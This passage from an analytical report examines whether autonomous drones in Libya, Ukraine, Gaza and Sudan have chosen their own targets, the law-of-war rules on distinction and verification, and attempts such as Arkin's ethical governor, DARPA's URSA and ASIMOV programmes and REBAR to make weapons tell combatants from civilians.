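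The experts do not state in their report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. They mention "significant casualties", which many readers took to be Haftar's soldiers. The press article in Rešlová's collection reads the phrase that way, and in Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn took it as a strong hint that people had died. But the phrase comes directly after a mention of the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air-defence system. The report says that "these" suffered significant casualties even when used in a "passive electro-optical role", which means tracking aircraft by camera with the radar off. Only an air-defence system can be used like that, so "these" must be the Pantsirs. Their crews may well have died when drones destroyed them, but the experts credit a combination of piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons with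 defeating the Pantsirs.

Nasu, writing soon after the headlines, also noted that the report does not state for certain that unsupervised systems killed people. Kallenborn thought that it "heavily implies" the use of machine-learning software in the attacks, but Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, was more sceptical. He accepted that an army *could* use the Kargu-2 autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's view seems better supported, since all the passage's evidence for autonomy concerns the drone's programming.

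Theatrum Belli's French analysis, *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, notes that the war and the pandemic kept the experts from travelling to the area, so they relied mainly on witnesses and social media material. A witness on the ground can describe a small drone diving at a truck, but can't tell whether a pilot several kilometres away was watching the truck on a screen.

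The attack, if confirmed, would have been new because the weapon would have used a trained image classifier to choose people. It would not have been the first attack by an autonomous weapon, since landmines and the Harpy came long before. Kallenborn noted that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but image software might still classify the child as a soldier.

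### How much autonomy Ukrainian and Russian drones use

The evidence from Ukraine is much better, because soldiers, manufacturers and investigators have all described how the drones work. It points mostly to terminal guidance. The Institute for the Study of War in 2025 and Meduza in 2026 both described drones that generally left the choice of target to a person.

The best-documented exception is the Zaporizhzhia attack, in which software apparently selected what to hit within a filling station that an operator had apparently chosen. Three civilians died although the software was searching for propane tanks, which shows that a trained classifier can lead to people's deaths without classifying a person.

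None of these accounts documents a drone selecting and attacking an individual person by itself. The software can probably do it, since at least one Ukrainian program has a category for infantry, and small, unpublicised trials against soldiers may have taken place. But drones that hunt people on their own do not appear to be a routine weapon of either army. Most people whom drones kill in this war die because a pilot chose to attack them.

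Drones in the fighting use software for terminal guidance but not to search for targets, apparently because pilots are still good at finding them, rather than because of any agreement or rule. The case for letting software search would get stronger if jamming reached the areas where pilots now look for targets, or if trained pilots ran short.

### Testing the claims about Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan

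GIGA (2026), a paper from a research institute in Hamburg, states that armies have deployed autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. It also refers to "heavy" deployment in recent conflicts, including those in Yemen and Iran, but does not describe any attack in which a weapon chose its own target.

A simple check is to ask who picks the individual target in each case.

| Weapon or program | What it reportedly does | Who picks the individual target |
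|---|---|---|
| Switchblade, in Ukraine | Attacks what its operator authorises | A person |
| Shahed-136 in its basic form, in Ukraine | Flies to coordinates entered before launch | A person |
| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Follow a target that the pilot has marked | A person |
| Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia | Looks for a class of object at a chosen site | Software |
| Targeting programs in Gaza | Recommend targets to officers | An officer, at least formally |

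The first two weapons are GIGA's examples from Ukraine, and its table lists both as having a "human in the loop". The label fits the Shahed poorly because nobody needs to watch it fly, but the basic version doesn't select its own target either. It flies to a target that a person has chosen, much as a cruise missile does. The paper's examples of weapons with humans out of the loop are the Harpy and an American cluster bomb whose parts search for vehicles by their heat. The paper gives their locations only as "multiple locations" and doesn't place either in Gaza or Sudan.

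The claim is true if autonomous weapons include systems that need continuous human authorisation. The paper adopts the Pentagon's definition, under which the weapon selects its targets, but later allows this broader one. Armies have certainly deployed such systems in Ukraine, and probably almost everywhere they fly modern drones. But a person makes the decision in most of these systems, so under the broader definition the claim no longer supports the paper's warnings about machines that make life-or-death decisions.

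The best-known software used in Gaza recommends targets to officers, who decide whether to strike, though whether they really control the outcome is a separate question. GIGA names no weapon or incident in Sudan. Armies may be using autonomous weapons in both places, and a future investigation might show it, but the claim as it stands conflates drones, software that helps find targets, and weapons that select targets themselves.

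### Why wreckage and video rarely settle the matter

Investigators who found the remains of a drone beside a burnt-out truck would struggle to tell whether a pilot or the software chose the truck. Kallenborn explains that autonomy is "a matter of programming", so a Kargu-2 in autonomous mode looks exactly like one that a pilot is flying.

Film of the attack does little to show whether a person or the software chose the target. From the ground, the drone's dive looks the same in both cases. Footage from the drone's own camera may show a box around the truck, but the software draws a box when it follows a target a pilot has marked, proposes a target for approval, or has chosen the target itself. A screen recording of a pilot marking the truck would be good evidence that a person chose it, but the army that holds the recording decides whether to publish it and where the clip begins.

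The wreckage may contain a camera and a small computer that can run a classifier, but terminal guidance needs the same parts. Investigators who recover the software may learn which classes it can recognise, and therefore what the drone was able to attack. They would still need the settings for that flight to know whether the drone was allowed to attack without a person. The explosion often destroys the memory that held those settings, and even intact memory may be encrypted.

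The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have piloted them by radio during the attack. This does not by itself show that software chose the target, because a drone flying a fixed course to programmed coordinates needs no antenna, nor does one piloted through a fibre-optic cable. The case that software chose the target is persuasive because the investigators also reported that the software had been trained to recognise propane tanks and that there were some at the site.

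Theatrum Belli argues that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could claim they flew fully autonomously. Intercepts would help, but they can mislead. Even if the radio is silent during the dive, a pilot may have marked the truck a minute earlier, before jamming cut the link. An active radio may only be sending back video while the drone's software chooses the target. Investigators would need a record of the whole flight, including what the pilot's commands meant.

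Anyone with the drone's logs and the operator's mission file could usually answer the question. The army that launched the attack has these records and has reasons to keep them secret, since they might help the enemy design better decoys or be evidence in a war-crimes case. Information is not much easier to get in peacetime. GIGA's table lists the autonomy of the SGR-A1, a stationary South Korean sentry gun on a well-watched border, as "unclear".

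The small number of confirmed cases is hard to interpret. If investigators can rarely prove that software chose a target, they will confirm few cases whether autonomous attacks are common or rare. Interviews with pilots and engineers are better evidence of what is usual, because thousands of people work with these drones and a widespread change would be difficult to hide. These interviews are the main reason to think that terminal guidance still dominates in Ukraine. They are much weaker evidence about a particular attack, or about a war such as Sudan's, where far fewer outsiders have been able to conduct interviews.

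## What does the law of war require an attacker to tell apart?

The same rules of war apply to a drone attack whether a pilot or software picked the target. Most of them are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it, but its basic duties also bind states as customary law.

### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The central duty is distinction. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to a war to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank meets this definition by its nature, but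 a hotel meets it only in some circumstances, such as when troops are staying there. Even if software recognises a hotel perfectly, that isn't enough to show that attacking it is lawful.

Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take "a direct part in hostilities". It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as firing without aiming at a specific military objective or using a weapon that cannot be aimed at one.

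Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. States disagree about how much doubt triggers this rule. Sari reports that Britain applies it only to "substantial doubt", while Norway forbids an attack unless the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. If a man were 60 per cent likely to be a fighter on the evidence, Norway's standard would not rule out attacking him, but the French and Spanish standard probably would.

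Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. They include prisoners, soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article covers anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an attacker can't use a failure to notice obvious signs as a defense.

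The precautions in Article 57 require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are lawful, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If a drone has no radio link, only its software can detect a change and call off the attack.

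### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so lawyers judge a commander on what he could reasonably have expected rather than on the outcome.

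Suppose a bus with 30 passengers has broken down beside a tank, and the commander thinks a strike on the tank would give each passenger a one in ten chance of dying. The expected toll is three deaths. Whether that is excessive depends partly on what the tank is doing. It may be about to break through a defended line, or it may be out of fuel and far from the fighting. A classifier could give the tank the same score in both cases. The treaty also doesn't specify how many civilian deaths destroying a tank can justify, so the commander has to judge.

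The proportionality rule limits only the incidental harm from attacks on military objectives. It never allows an attacker to aim at civilians, however few would die.

### When a civilian loses protection

The treaty does not define taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC proposed a definition after five meetings with legal experts, which Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, set out as three tests. An act must pass all of them:

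1. *Threshold of harm.* The act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects.
2. *Direct causation.* The act would cause that harm in a single step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that would.
3. *Belligerent nexus.* The act is specifically designed to help one party to the conflict by harming another.

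A lookout in an ambush passes all three tests, but a cook who feeds the same fighters at the front fails the second. Planting a roadside bomb also passes all three. According to Melzer, assembling one in a workshop does not, though the experts were divided on this. The third test can depend entirely on purpose. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from an army base for personal gain keeps his protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it, even though both thefts would look the same on camera.

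Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose protection only while the act lasts, including any preparation and travel that form part of it. A farmer who laid one mine last week, for example, is not a lawful target while he hoes his field. Civilians can lose and regain protection repeatedly, which lawyers call the "revolving door". People whose continuing role in an organised armed group is to fight can be attacked for as long as they keep that role, even while they sleep.

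The guidance is not binding, and some states disagree with parts of it. According to the Pentagon's law of war manual, the United States has not accepted significant parts of the guidance as customary law. Israel's Supreme Court had already rejected the revolving door for some civilians in 2006, holding that a civilian who joins a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of attacks can also be attacked during the rests between them. In *Totality of the Circumstances*, a personal critique, the American lawyer Krebsbach (2017) argued that the guidance gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and counts too few acts as direct participation.

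### Four pairs that look alike to a camera

| Pair | Fact that decides the law | Could a sensor observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier and hunter, both with rifles | Membership of the armed forces, or direct participation | It could observe a uniform or an attack, but not membership |
| Fighter and medic | Assignment to medical duties, with no hostile acts outside them | It could observe an emblem on display, but not the assignment |
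| Soldier aiming and soldier surrendering | A clear expression of the intention to surrender | Often, with a good view and enough time |
| Farmer digging and man laying a mine | What he is burying, and why | Sometimes the object, rarely the purpose |

Carrying a rifle does not make someone a lawful target, because a soldier may be attacked even when unarmed and a civilian hunter is protected even while shooting at a deer. Uniforms are good evidence in a war between regular armies, but hunters also wear camouflage and some fighters wear civilian clothes. Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that where fighters wear no uniform, troops must often hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act. He thinks software could follow the same rule by recognising, for example, a man pointing a weapon at friendly soldiers.

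That rule would spare the hunter but not every civilian. According to Melzer, people who use necessary force to defend themselves against soldiers who are looting, raping or murdering keep their protection, because they are not acting to help a party to the conflict. On video, they would look like people in ordinary clothes shooting at soldiers.

A military medic may wear the same uniform as the fighters and carry a light weapon to defend himself and his patients. A red cross armband helps identify him if the camera can pick it out, but his legal protection doesn't depend on it, so he is still protected if mud covers it. Failing to detect an armband is therefore very weak evidence that someone is not a medic.

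Surrender is the easiest status for a machine to recognise because the law requires an outward sign. Wood stresses that an attacker need not work out what anyone is thinking, and that software can recognise people laying down their weapons and raising their hands. The ICRC objects that there is no single agreed sign. For example, Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC adds that a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. A few seconds of clear video should be enough to tell those movements apart, but a diving drone may not have that long.

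Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise. A man lying still may be unconscious, hiding or waiting to shoot, and a wound protects him only if it leaves him unable to defend himself. Wood relies on the rule that attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman standing in a trench is expected to notice a wounded man there, while the pilot of a fast jet is not. By that standard, a good deal should be expected of someone piloting a small drone a few metres away, who might well see on the video that the man was helpless.

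In the last pair, the camera may show a mine going into the hole, or only the man's back. Even a clear view of the mine may not show whether he is laying it, because he may be a farmer lifting it out of his field. Earlier events are often better evidence. Someone who watched him collect the mine from an armed group's store knows much more than any single image could show. A drone that arrives ten minutes late will find a man walking along a road with a spade. On Melzer's account, a man who has laid a mine is still participating on his way home, until he has put away his equipment and gone back to other activities.

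A person looking at the same pictures would often be just as unsure. But people can wait, call another unit or ask what happened earlier. If they still doubt that the man in the pictures is a fighter, they must treat him as a civilian.

### Must the weapon itself distinguish?

Wood argues that the law requires the people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself, to make these distinctions. Critics often argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they can't do this, but rifles and bombs can't either. If a commander sends a drone that attacks anything shaped like a vehicle into an area where the only vehicles are enemy tanks, the attack can satisfy the requirement of distinction even though the drone can't tell a tank from a bus. A weapon's limitations restrict where and when people may use it, but do not make it unlawful everywhere.

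Wood extends this with a hypothetical case. An enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. He assumes the centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would identify the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them, but it would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone, and must use it if the bomb is the only alternative.

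Wood argues that the commander is aiming at the command centre in both cases, even though the bomb would kill the cleaner incidentally and the drone would pick the cleaner as a target. In Wood's view, the drone cannot "attack" anyone because it is not an agent and only carries out a process that the commander started. This is persuasive about who is responsible, but the case depends on the building, which the commander could lawfully have destroyed with the cleaner inside. If he sends the same drone to hunt soldiers across open farmland, there is no building to aim at. Each strike is then lawful only if the person it hits is a lawful target, so a strike on a farmer with a hoe would be unlawful.

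The comparison also leaves out other weapons. The ICRC argues that an attacker may have to choose a weapon without autonomy if a feasible one would let a person step in to prevent civilian harm. If a pilot could fly the same drone through the building and recognise the mop, Article 57 would favour using a pilot.

The ICRC agrees with Wood that the duty falls on people, and bases its case against many autonomous weapons on that point. It argues that because users do not know what the weapon will strike, they must make sure before activating it that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. That is realistic only under tight limits. The ICRC would allow such weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians.

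Wood and the ICRC disagree about foreseeable mistakes. Wood thinks an attacker could lawfully use an anti-tank weapon that might hit some construction vehicles working near enemy tanks, provided the tanks are important enough and no more discriminating weapon is available. The ICRC calls it indiscriminate to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC seems to have the better argument when the crew expects such mistakes. Wood weighs them under proportionality, but that rule covers harm incidental to a strike on a tank, which doesn't include a strike on an excavator with no tank nearby. His view is stronger when the risk is remote, since human gunners also make mistakes and the law requires only feasible care.

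They disagree more sharply about weapons that target people. A tank in an empty desert will almost certainly still be a military objective an hour after the weapon is launched, but a soldier there can surrender or fall unconscious within seconds and stop being a lawful target, even with no civilians in the area. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, and wants a treaty to ban it. It warns that swarms unable to recognise surrender or wounds could leave no survivors, and waging war on the basis that there will be none is itself a crime. Wood would decide case by case, and would let a commander accept considerable risk where failure could bring strategic disaster.

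### Verifying a target that nobody has chosen yet

Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", but when a crew launches an autonomous weapon, nobody knows which objects those will be. Sari divides verification into four tasks. Someone or something must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether such a target is lawful, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one this reasoning covers. He calls the last task individuation.

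People decide before launching a Harpy that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the weapon does all or part of the other three tasks. Sari still considers the weapon's share modest, because the radar signal itself defines the target. A camera-guided weapon that searches for several kinds of vehicle does more, because it must rely on proxy features such as shape.

On this analysis, a crew cannot finish verifying the target at launch. The crew may know that rocket launchers are military objectives, but not whether the shape in the camera is a launcher or a lorry. Sari therefore argues that the duty to verify continues until the weapon has identified a particular object. Until then, the crew also cannot finish weighing proportionality, because the civilian harm depends on which object the weapon attacks and what is around it.

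Sari uses this against the ICRC's position that people must make all the legal assessments before activation. He argues that if only people may verify targets, and they cannot do so before the weapon has found one, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe. He concludes that the ICRC should stop insisting that machines may never make legal assessments. His argument is weaker than he suggests. If a crew knows that every vehicle on a road will be an enemy tank for as long as the drone is active, it has in effect verified whichever vehicle the drone hits. The limits that the ICRC wants are meant to create that situation. Sari's argument is much stronger when the crew can't be sure what will be on the road.

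According to Sari, Article 57 does not require people to verify targets themselves, although they remain legally responsible for verification. He thinks people must do the check, other things being equal, if they could feasibly do it more reliably than the software. But if a human check would take so long that the military advantage disappeared, a sufficiently reliable machine could do all four tasks.

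He also argues that software can follow the rule on doubt by not firing when its confidence is below a set threshold. That works only if the score measures the doubt that matters in law. A classifier may correctly label someone "man with rifle" with a score of 0.97, but that score gives no indication of whether he is a soldier or a hunter.

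## Can a machine be programmed or trained to tell combatants from civilians?

The law requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, but a camera image may not show the difference. Engineers have tried to solve this by coding the law as rules and by training software on examples that people have labelled. Armed forces more often avoid the problem by giving the weapon an easier task, such as attacking only radars.

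### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to write the law as rules is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed between 2007 and 2009 with US Army funding. They named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and works in four steps.

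1. The governor turns data from the sensors, the mission orders and outside intelligence into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted area". One of these is that separate recognition software has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. The governor checks a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and some from the orders for that mission. If any applies, it blocks the attack.
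3. It checks a list of obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If none applies, it also blocks the attack.
4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least damage while still destroying the target. If even that damage is too great for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack.

Let D mean that the software has identified the target, let each F be a prohibition that applies, and let each O be an obligation that applies. The first three steps then allow an attack only if

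D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A sensible feature of this design is that the weapon holds fire by default. If it meets a situation that nobody foresaw, probably no obligation covers it.

In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The control software proposes an attack, as it does in this demonstration whenever it identifies an enemy. The soldiers are inside the permitted area, but they are also near a cultural landmark. One rule prohibits attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason without checking the obligations.

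This attack was prohibited because of the cemetery, not because the people there were mourners. The prohibition would not have applied if the same people had been standing on a road far from any landmark. The result would then have depended on the other rules and on whether any software had classified the mourners as civilians.

In a second simulation, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor is obligated to attack convoys, and no prohibition applies. It finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It permits the attack because the convoy's importance, rated 2 on a scale of 5, allows a low level of civilian harm.

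Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics and a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, thinks this kind of software can handle only the easy part of proportionality. Sharkey (2012) writes in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that choosing a different bomb might mean 50 children die at a school instead of 200. The hard part is deciding whether to attack at all. In Arkin's prototype, people had largely made that decision already when they rated the target's importance and set how much harm each rating allowed.

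### What the rules need to be told

The table below shows how the governor's logic applies to four invented cases. In each case, the only relevant rules are an obligation to attack enemy fighters and a prohibition on attacking anyone who is surrendering.

| What is really happening | Input: "enemy fighter" | Input: "surrendering" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier advances | True | False | Attack |
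| A soldier surrenders and the software detects it | True | True | Hold fire |
| A soldier surrenders and the software misses it | True | False | Attack |
| A farmer carries a hoe that the software takes for a rifle | True | False | Attack |

The advancing soldier, the farmer and the soldier whose surrender went unnoticed all produce the same inputs, so no rule that uses only these inputs could treat them differently. The governor applies the law correctly in all four cases if its inputs are true, but finding out whether they are true is most of the problem.

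Arkin acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the research. His design includes a measure of certainty for each target, but nothing in the governor produces it. Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" that relies on information from other systems not yet built, and writes that it could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. The prototype did have a simple program for applying logical rules, so he goes too far in adding that it has no inference engine.

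Sharkey also repeats a warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott that programmers mislead themselves when they name parts of a program after what they hope those parts will do. McDermott suggested meaningless names such as "G0034" instead. The warning applies to the cemetery rule, which contains a variable called "TargetDiscriminated". If the variable were called "G0034", readers would ask sooner where its value came from.

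Later work on rules has kept the assumption. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) give their simulated weapon a "trusted" system for recognising targets, then study how software should weigh protecting its own side's troops against proportionality. When they calculated the weights from simulated data alone, protecting troops received 54 per cent. Including an expert's expectations reduced that to 7 per cent and reversed the ranking of the two scenarios in which the weapon might be used. They also argue that casualties should count for less if they are high in every simulation, because they do not help to tell the options apart, though a commander would probably find this a strange reason to care less about them.

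*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) describes a way to improve rules for civilian robots. A language model generates situations in which a rule would give a bad result, then amends the rule to cover them. This could find gaps in a list like Arkin's before anyone used it. It would not help the farmer, because the error in his case is in the input rather than the rule.

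### Learning from labelled images

Training a system on images doesn't require anyone to write down what a combatant looks like, but someone has to label the images. A labeller who sees a man beside a pickup truck can safely label him "person", or perhaps "person holding a long object". If the only choices are "combatant" and "civilian", the labeller has to guess, and the training process treats the guess as the correct answer.

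The labels would depend partly on who assigned them. Office workers with no military experience would probably go by clothes and weapons. Soldiers who had served in the area would know more, but would bring their own army's assumptions. Intelligence officers could sometimes find out who the man was, but only if somebody had investigated him. Even then the record could be wrong, because an army that has killed a man has a reason to record him as a fighter.

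Lawyers would not settle every case either. Under the Red Cross guidance, a civilian who assembles bombs in a workshop keeps his protection, but an army that rejects that part of the guidance could label him a lawful target. Two armies could therefore label the same footage differently, both in good faith, and train weapons that attack different people. The right label can also change from one day to the next, because a civilian who takes part in the fighting usually loses protection only while he does so.

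Ordinary testing can miss these mistakes. Suppose labellers mark 1,000 armed men as combatants, and 300 of them are hunters, herders or guards. If the same labellers also prepare the test images, a classifier that copies them perfectly will score 100 per cent and still be wrong about three armed men in ten. Developers would need separate evidence of who the men were to find these errors, because the test only measures how often the classifier agrees with the labellers.

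If legal status is not visible, training relies on whatever visible features correlate with the label. Each of these proxies leads the system to mistake some civilians for combatants and some combatants for civilians.

| Proxy | Protected people it could make targets | Lawful targets it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Medics, wounded soldiers, hunters in camouflage | Fighters in civilian clothes |
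| Weapon | Hunters, herders, guards | Lookouts, unarmed soldiers |
| Age and sex | Young men who take no part in the fighting | Women and older men who fight |
| Place | People who live or work near a base | Fighters who are somewhere else |

Age and sex are the hardest of these to defend, because being a young man is not part of the legal test. But if most of the people labelled "combatant" are young men, training will tend to favour features that young men share. Developers can't prevent this just by leaving age and sex out of the labels, because height, clothing and gait also reveal them.

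A proxy that works in one place may fail in another. Suppose 90 of every 100 armed men are fighters in the district where the developers collected their images, but only 20 of every 100 in the next valley, where herders carry rifles. Software that treats every armed man as a fighter would be wrong about 10 per cent of them in the first district and 80 per cent in the second, even if it recognised rifles perfectly in both. Fighters who know that the software looks for rifles can also hide theirs under blankets, in which case it would miss them and still flag the herders.

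Labelling what people do is more promising than labelling who they are. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* proposes holding fire on people without uniforms until they commit a hostile act, and labels for actions would suit that rule. The law helps a little, because fighters who cannot otherwise distinguish themselves from civilians must carry their weapons openly during an engagement, and beforehand while the enemy can see them.

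The article concedes that this approach would miss many lawful targets, including people who direct mortar fire by telephone. A weapon built this way could help defend a position against people shooting at it. It would be far less useful for finding fighters before they attack, which is much of what armies want from drones.

### Giving the weapon an easier task

An army can try to avoid the problem by letting the weapon attack only objects such as tanks, radars or warships, only where there are no civilians, and only for a short time. The weapon then has to identify a type of object, which sensors can often do, rather than a person's legal status. People make the remaining judgments before launch, when there is usually more time and information than during a drone's dive.

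Identifying targets by the type of object can work very well at sea and in the air. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that warships don't look like civilian vessels, and that anti-missile systems fire at objects that can only be hostile. On land, knowing the type of object is less useful. Sharkey notes that a Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives at radars, cannot tell whether a radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery or is on the roof of a school. Even if the radar is military, the presence of children underneath is legally relevant, and a weapon that senses only radar signals can't detect them.

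Limiting the area leaves people to judge whether civilians are there. That is easier than judging each person separately, but they can get it wrong. After an army tells the residents of a town to leave, some who are old, ill or poor will probably stay. People can also enter the area, since a boundary in the drone's software doesn't keep them out.

The search time should also be limited, because a civilian is more likely to enter the area the longer the drone searches. If civilian vehicles reach an otherwise empty stretch of road at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one arrives in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/10). This is about 2.5 per cent for a drone that searches for 15 minutes and about 45 per cent for one that waits six hours. A commander who relies on the road being empty should therefore want a short search, even though long endurance is a selling point of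 loitering munitions.

Even when the target is a tank, its crew may climb out and raise their hands in surrender while the drone is diving, and software that detects only tanks will not detect them. Commanders can reduce this risk by limiting the weapon to a single strike, so that it cannot attack the wounded survivors again.

The most serious limitation is that the enemy decides what targets are available. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and deliver assault troops. A drone restricted to tanks would let those troops through. If the army added vans to the target list, the drone would have to tell a van full of soldiers from one carrying casualties or a family, which is the kind of judgment the restriction was meant to avoid. Narrow tasks are much more useful in wars between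 armies with plenty of heavy equipment than against infantry in a city.

### URSA's attempt to identify hostile people

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had a programme, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), that aimed to find hostile people in cities before American troops came into contact with them. According to DARPA's *URSA* page, drones and other sensors would help to separate hostile people from innocent ones, and humans would make the final decision about how to respond.

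URSA's most interesting idea was that the machines could prompt people to react as well as watch them. According to GCN (2018), a magazine about government technology, the system would measure how people responded to "natural or created stimuli" and use their behaviour to help work out their intentions. A drone might, for example, play a recorded warning to a man walking towards a checkpoint and record whether he stopped. His response would provide evidence that the first picture of him could not. Soldiers at checkpoints do much the same.

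But a reaction to a warning is another proxy. The man may be deaf, may not understand the language, or may run because a drone has just shouted at him. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) had already argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, because that requires understanding their intentions. A warning gives an innocent person a chance to turn back, but it may also make a frightened one look more suspicious.

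The army officer who ran URSA, Philip Root, brought in ethics advisers at the start. He told Defense One that this was the first time his office had considered doing so (*Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, 2019). *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019) reports that four companies worked on the first phase. DARPA's page on URSA gives no figures for how often the system judged people correctly, so the program's aims show that the Pentagon considered the problem worth paying to solve, but not that anyone solved it.

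### ASIMOV and a drone that ignored bystanders

DARPA's next programme in this area, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), was to build tests that measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well an autonomous weapon behaves in it. Seven contractors received awards in 2024. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible", the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in an announcement from DARPA (2024).

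DARPA deliberately left much of the identification problem out of ASIMOV. The call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), states that the objective is to measure how weapons reason about difficult attacks, not how well their software detects and classifies objects. Studying the two separately is reasonable, but a weapon could reason well and still kill the farmer, for the same reason that Arkin's governor could.

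The most informative published result probably comes from this programme. Kitware (2024), a software company, announced a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract and listed its partners. Several of those partners also appear in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which credits DARPA funding but doesn't name ASIMOV. *REBAR* presents a way to score autonomous systems and tries it on a simulated four-rotor drone that searches an area for military targets and reports them.

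The drone did well at classifying civilian bystanders and enemy personnel and vehicles, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians nearby, even in easy conditions, and Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it where bystanders are likely. The drone may have marked these targets because it apparently had no instruction to hold back when civilians were present. The conditions the researchers list for marking a target include a sufficient detection score, views from several angles and the same label across successive frames, none of which concerns bystanders.

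The good classification results do not show that software can recognise legal status. In a simulation, the designers decide which figures are enemies and which are bystanders, so there is always a correct answer to score against. They can also make the two groups look different, while a real fighter may dress like everyone else on the street.

The scoring method can also give a drone a higher score for failing a test. The score is the lowest difficulty among the tests the drone passes. Suppose it faces three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes them all, it scores 30, but if it fails the easiest one, it scores 50. Anyone who read only the main score would think the drone had improved. The failure appears in a separate figure, called confidence, which falls from 100 to 67 per cent.

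### Sharkey's objections after newer models

In 2012, Sharkey gave three reasons why robots could not comply with the rule of distinction: their sensors were inadequate, programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, and machines lacked the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use. Models that interpret images and describe them in words have since weakened all three reasons, but not equally.

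Advances in software have weakened Sharkey's objection about sensing more than his others. He wrote that cameras and other sensors might reveal that something was a human but "could not tell us much else", and he expected only limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Far sooner than that, software can pick out clothing, posture, carried objects and raised hands in a clear image. Darkness, distance and hidden weapons still make this difficult, and even a better camera cannot show whether a man has joined an armed group.

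The lack of a precise definition of a civilian is now less of an obstacle to programming. Sharkey complained that computers need exact procedures, while the 1977 treaty defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. A developer can now give a language model the legal tests in ordinary English and ask it to apply them. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests such models on 136 military scenarios, some involving human shields or military targets beside protected buildings.

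A model may well reason correctly from a sentence such as "the man took a mine from the group's store and is burying it beside a patrol route", so the definition no longer needs to be written as code. But the drone's camera shows only a man digging, and applying the definition still depends on facts that the picture may not contain.

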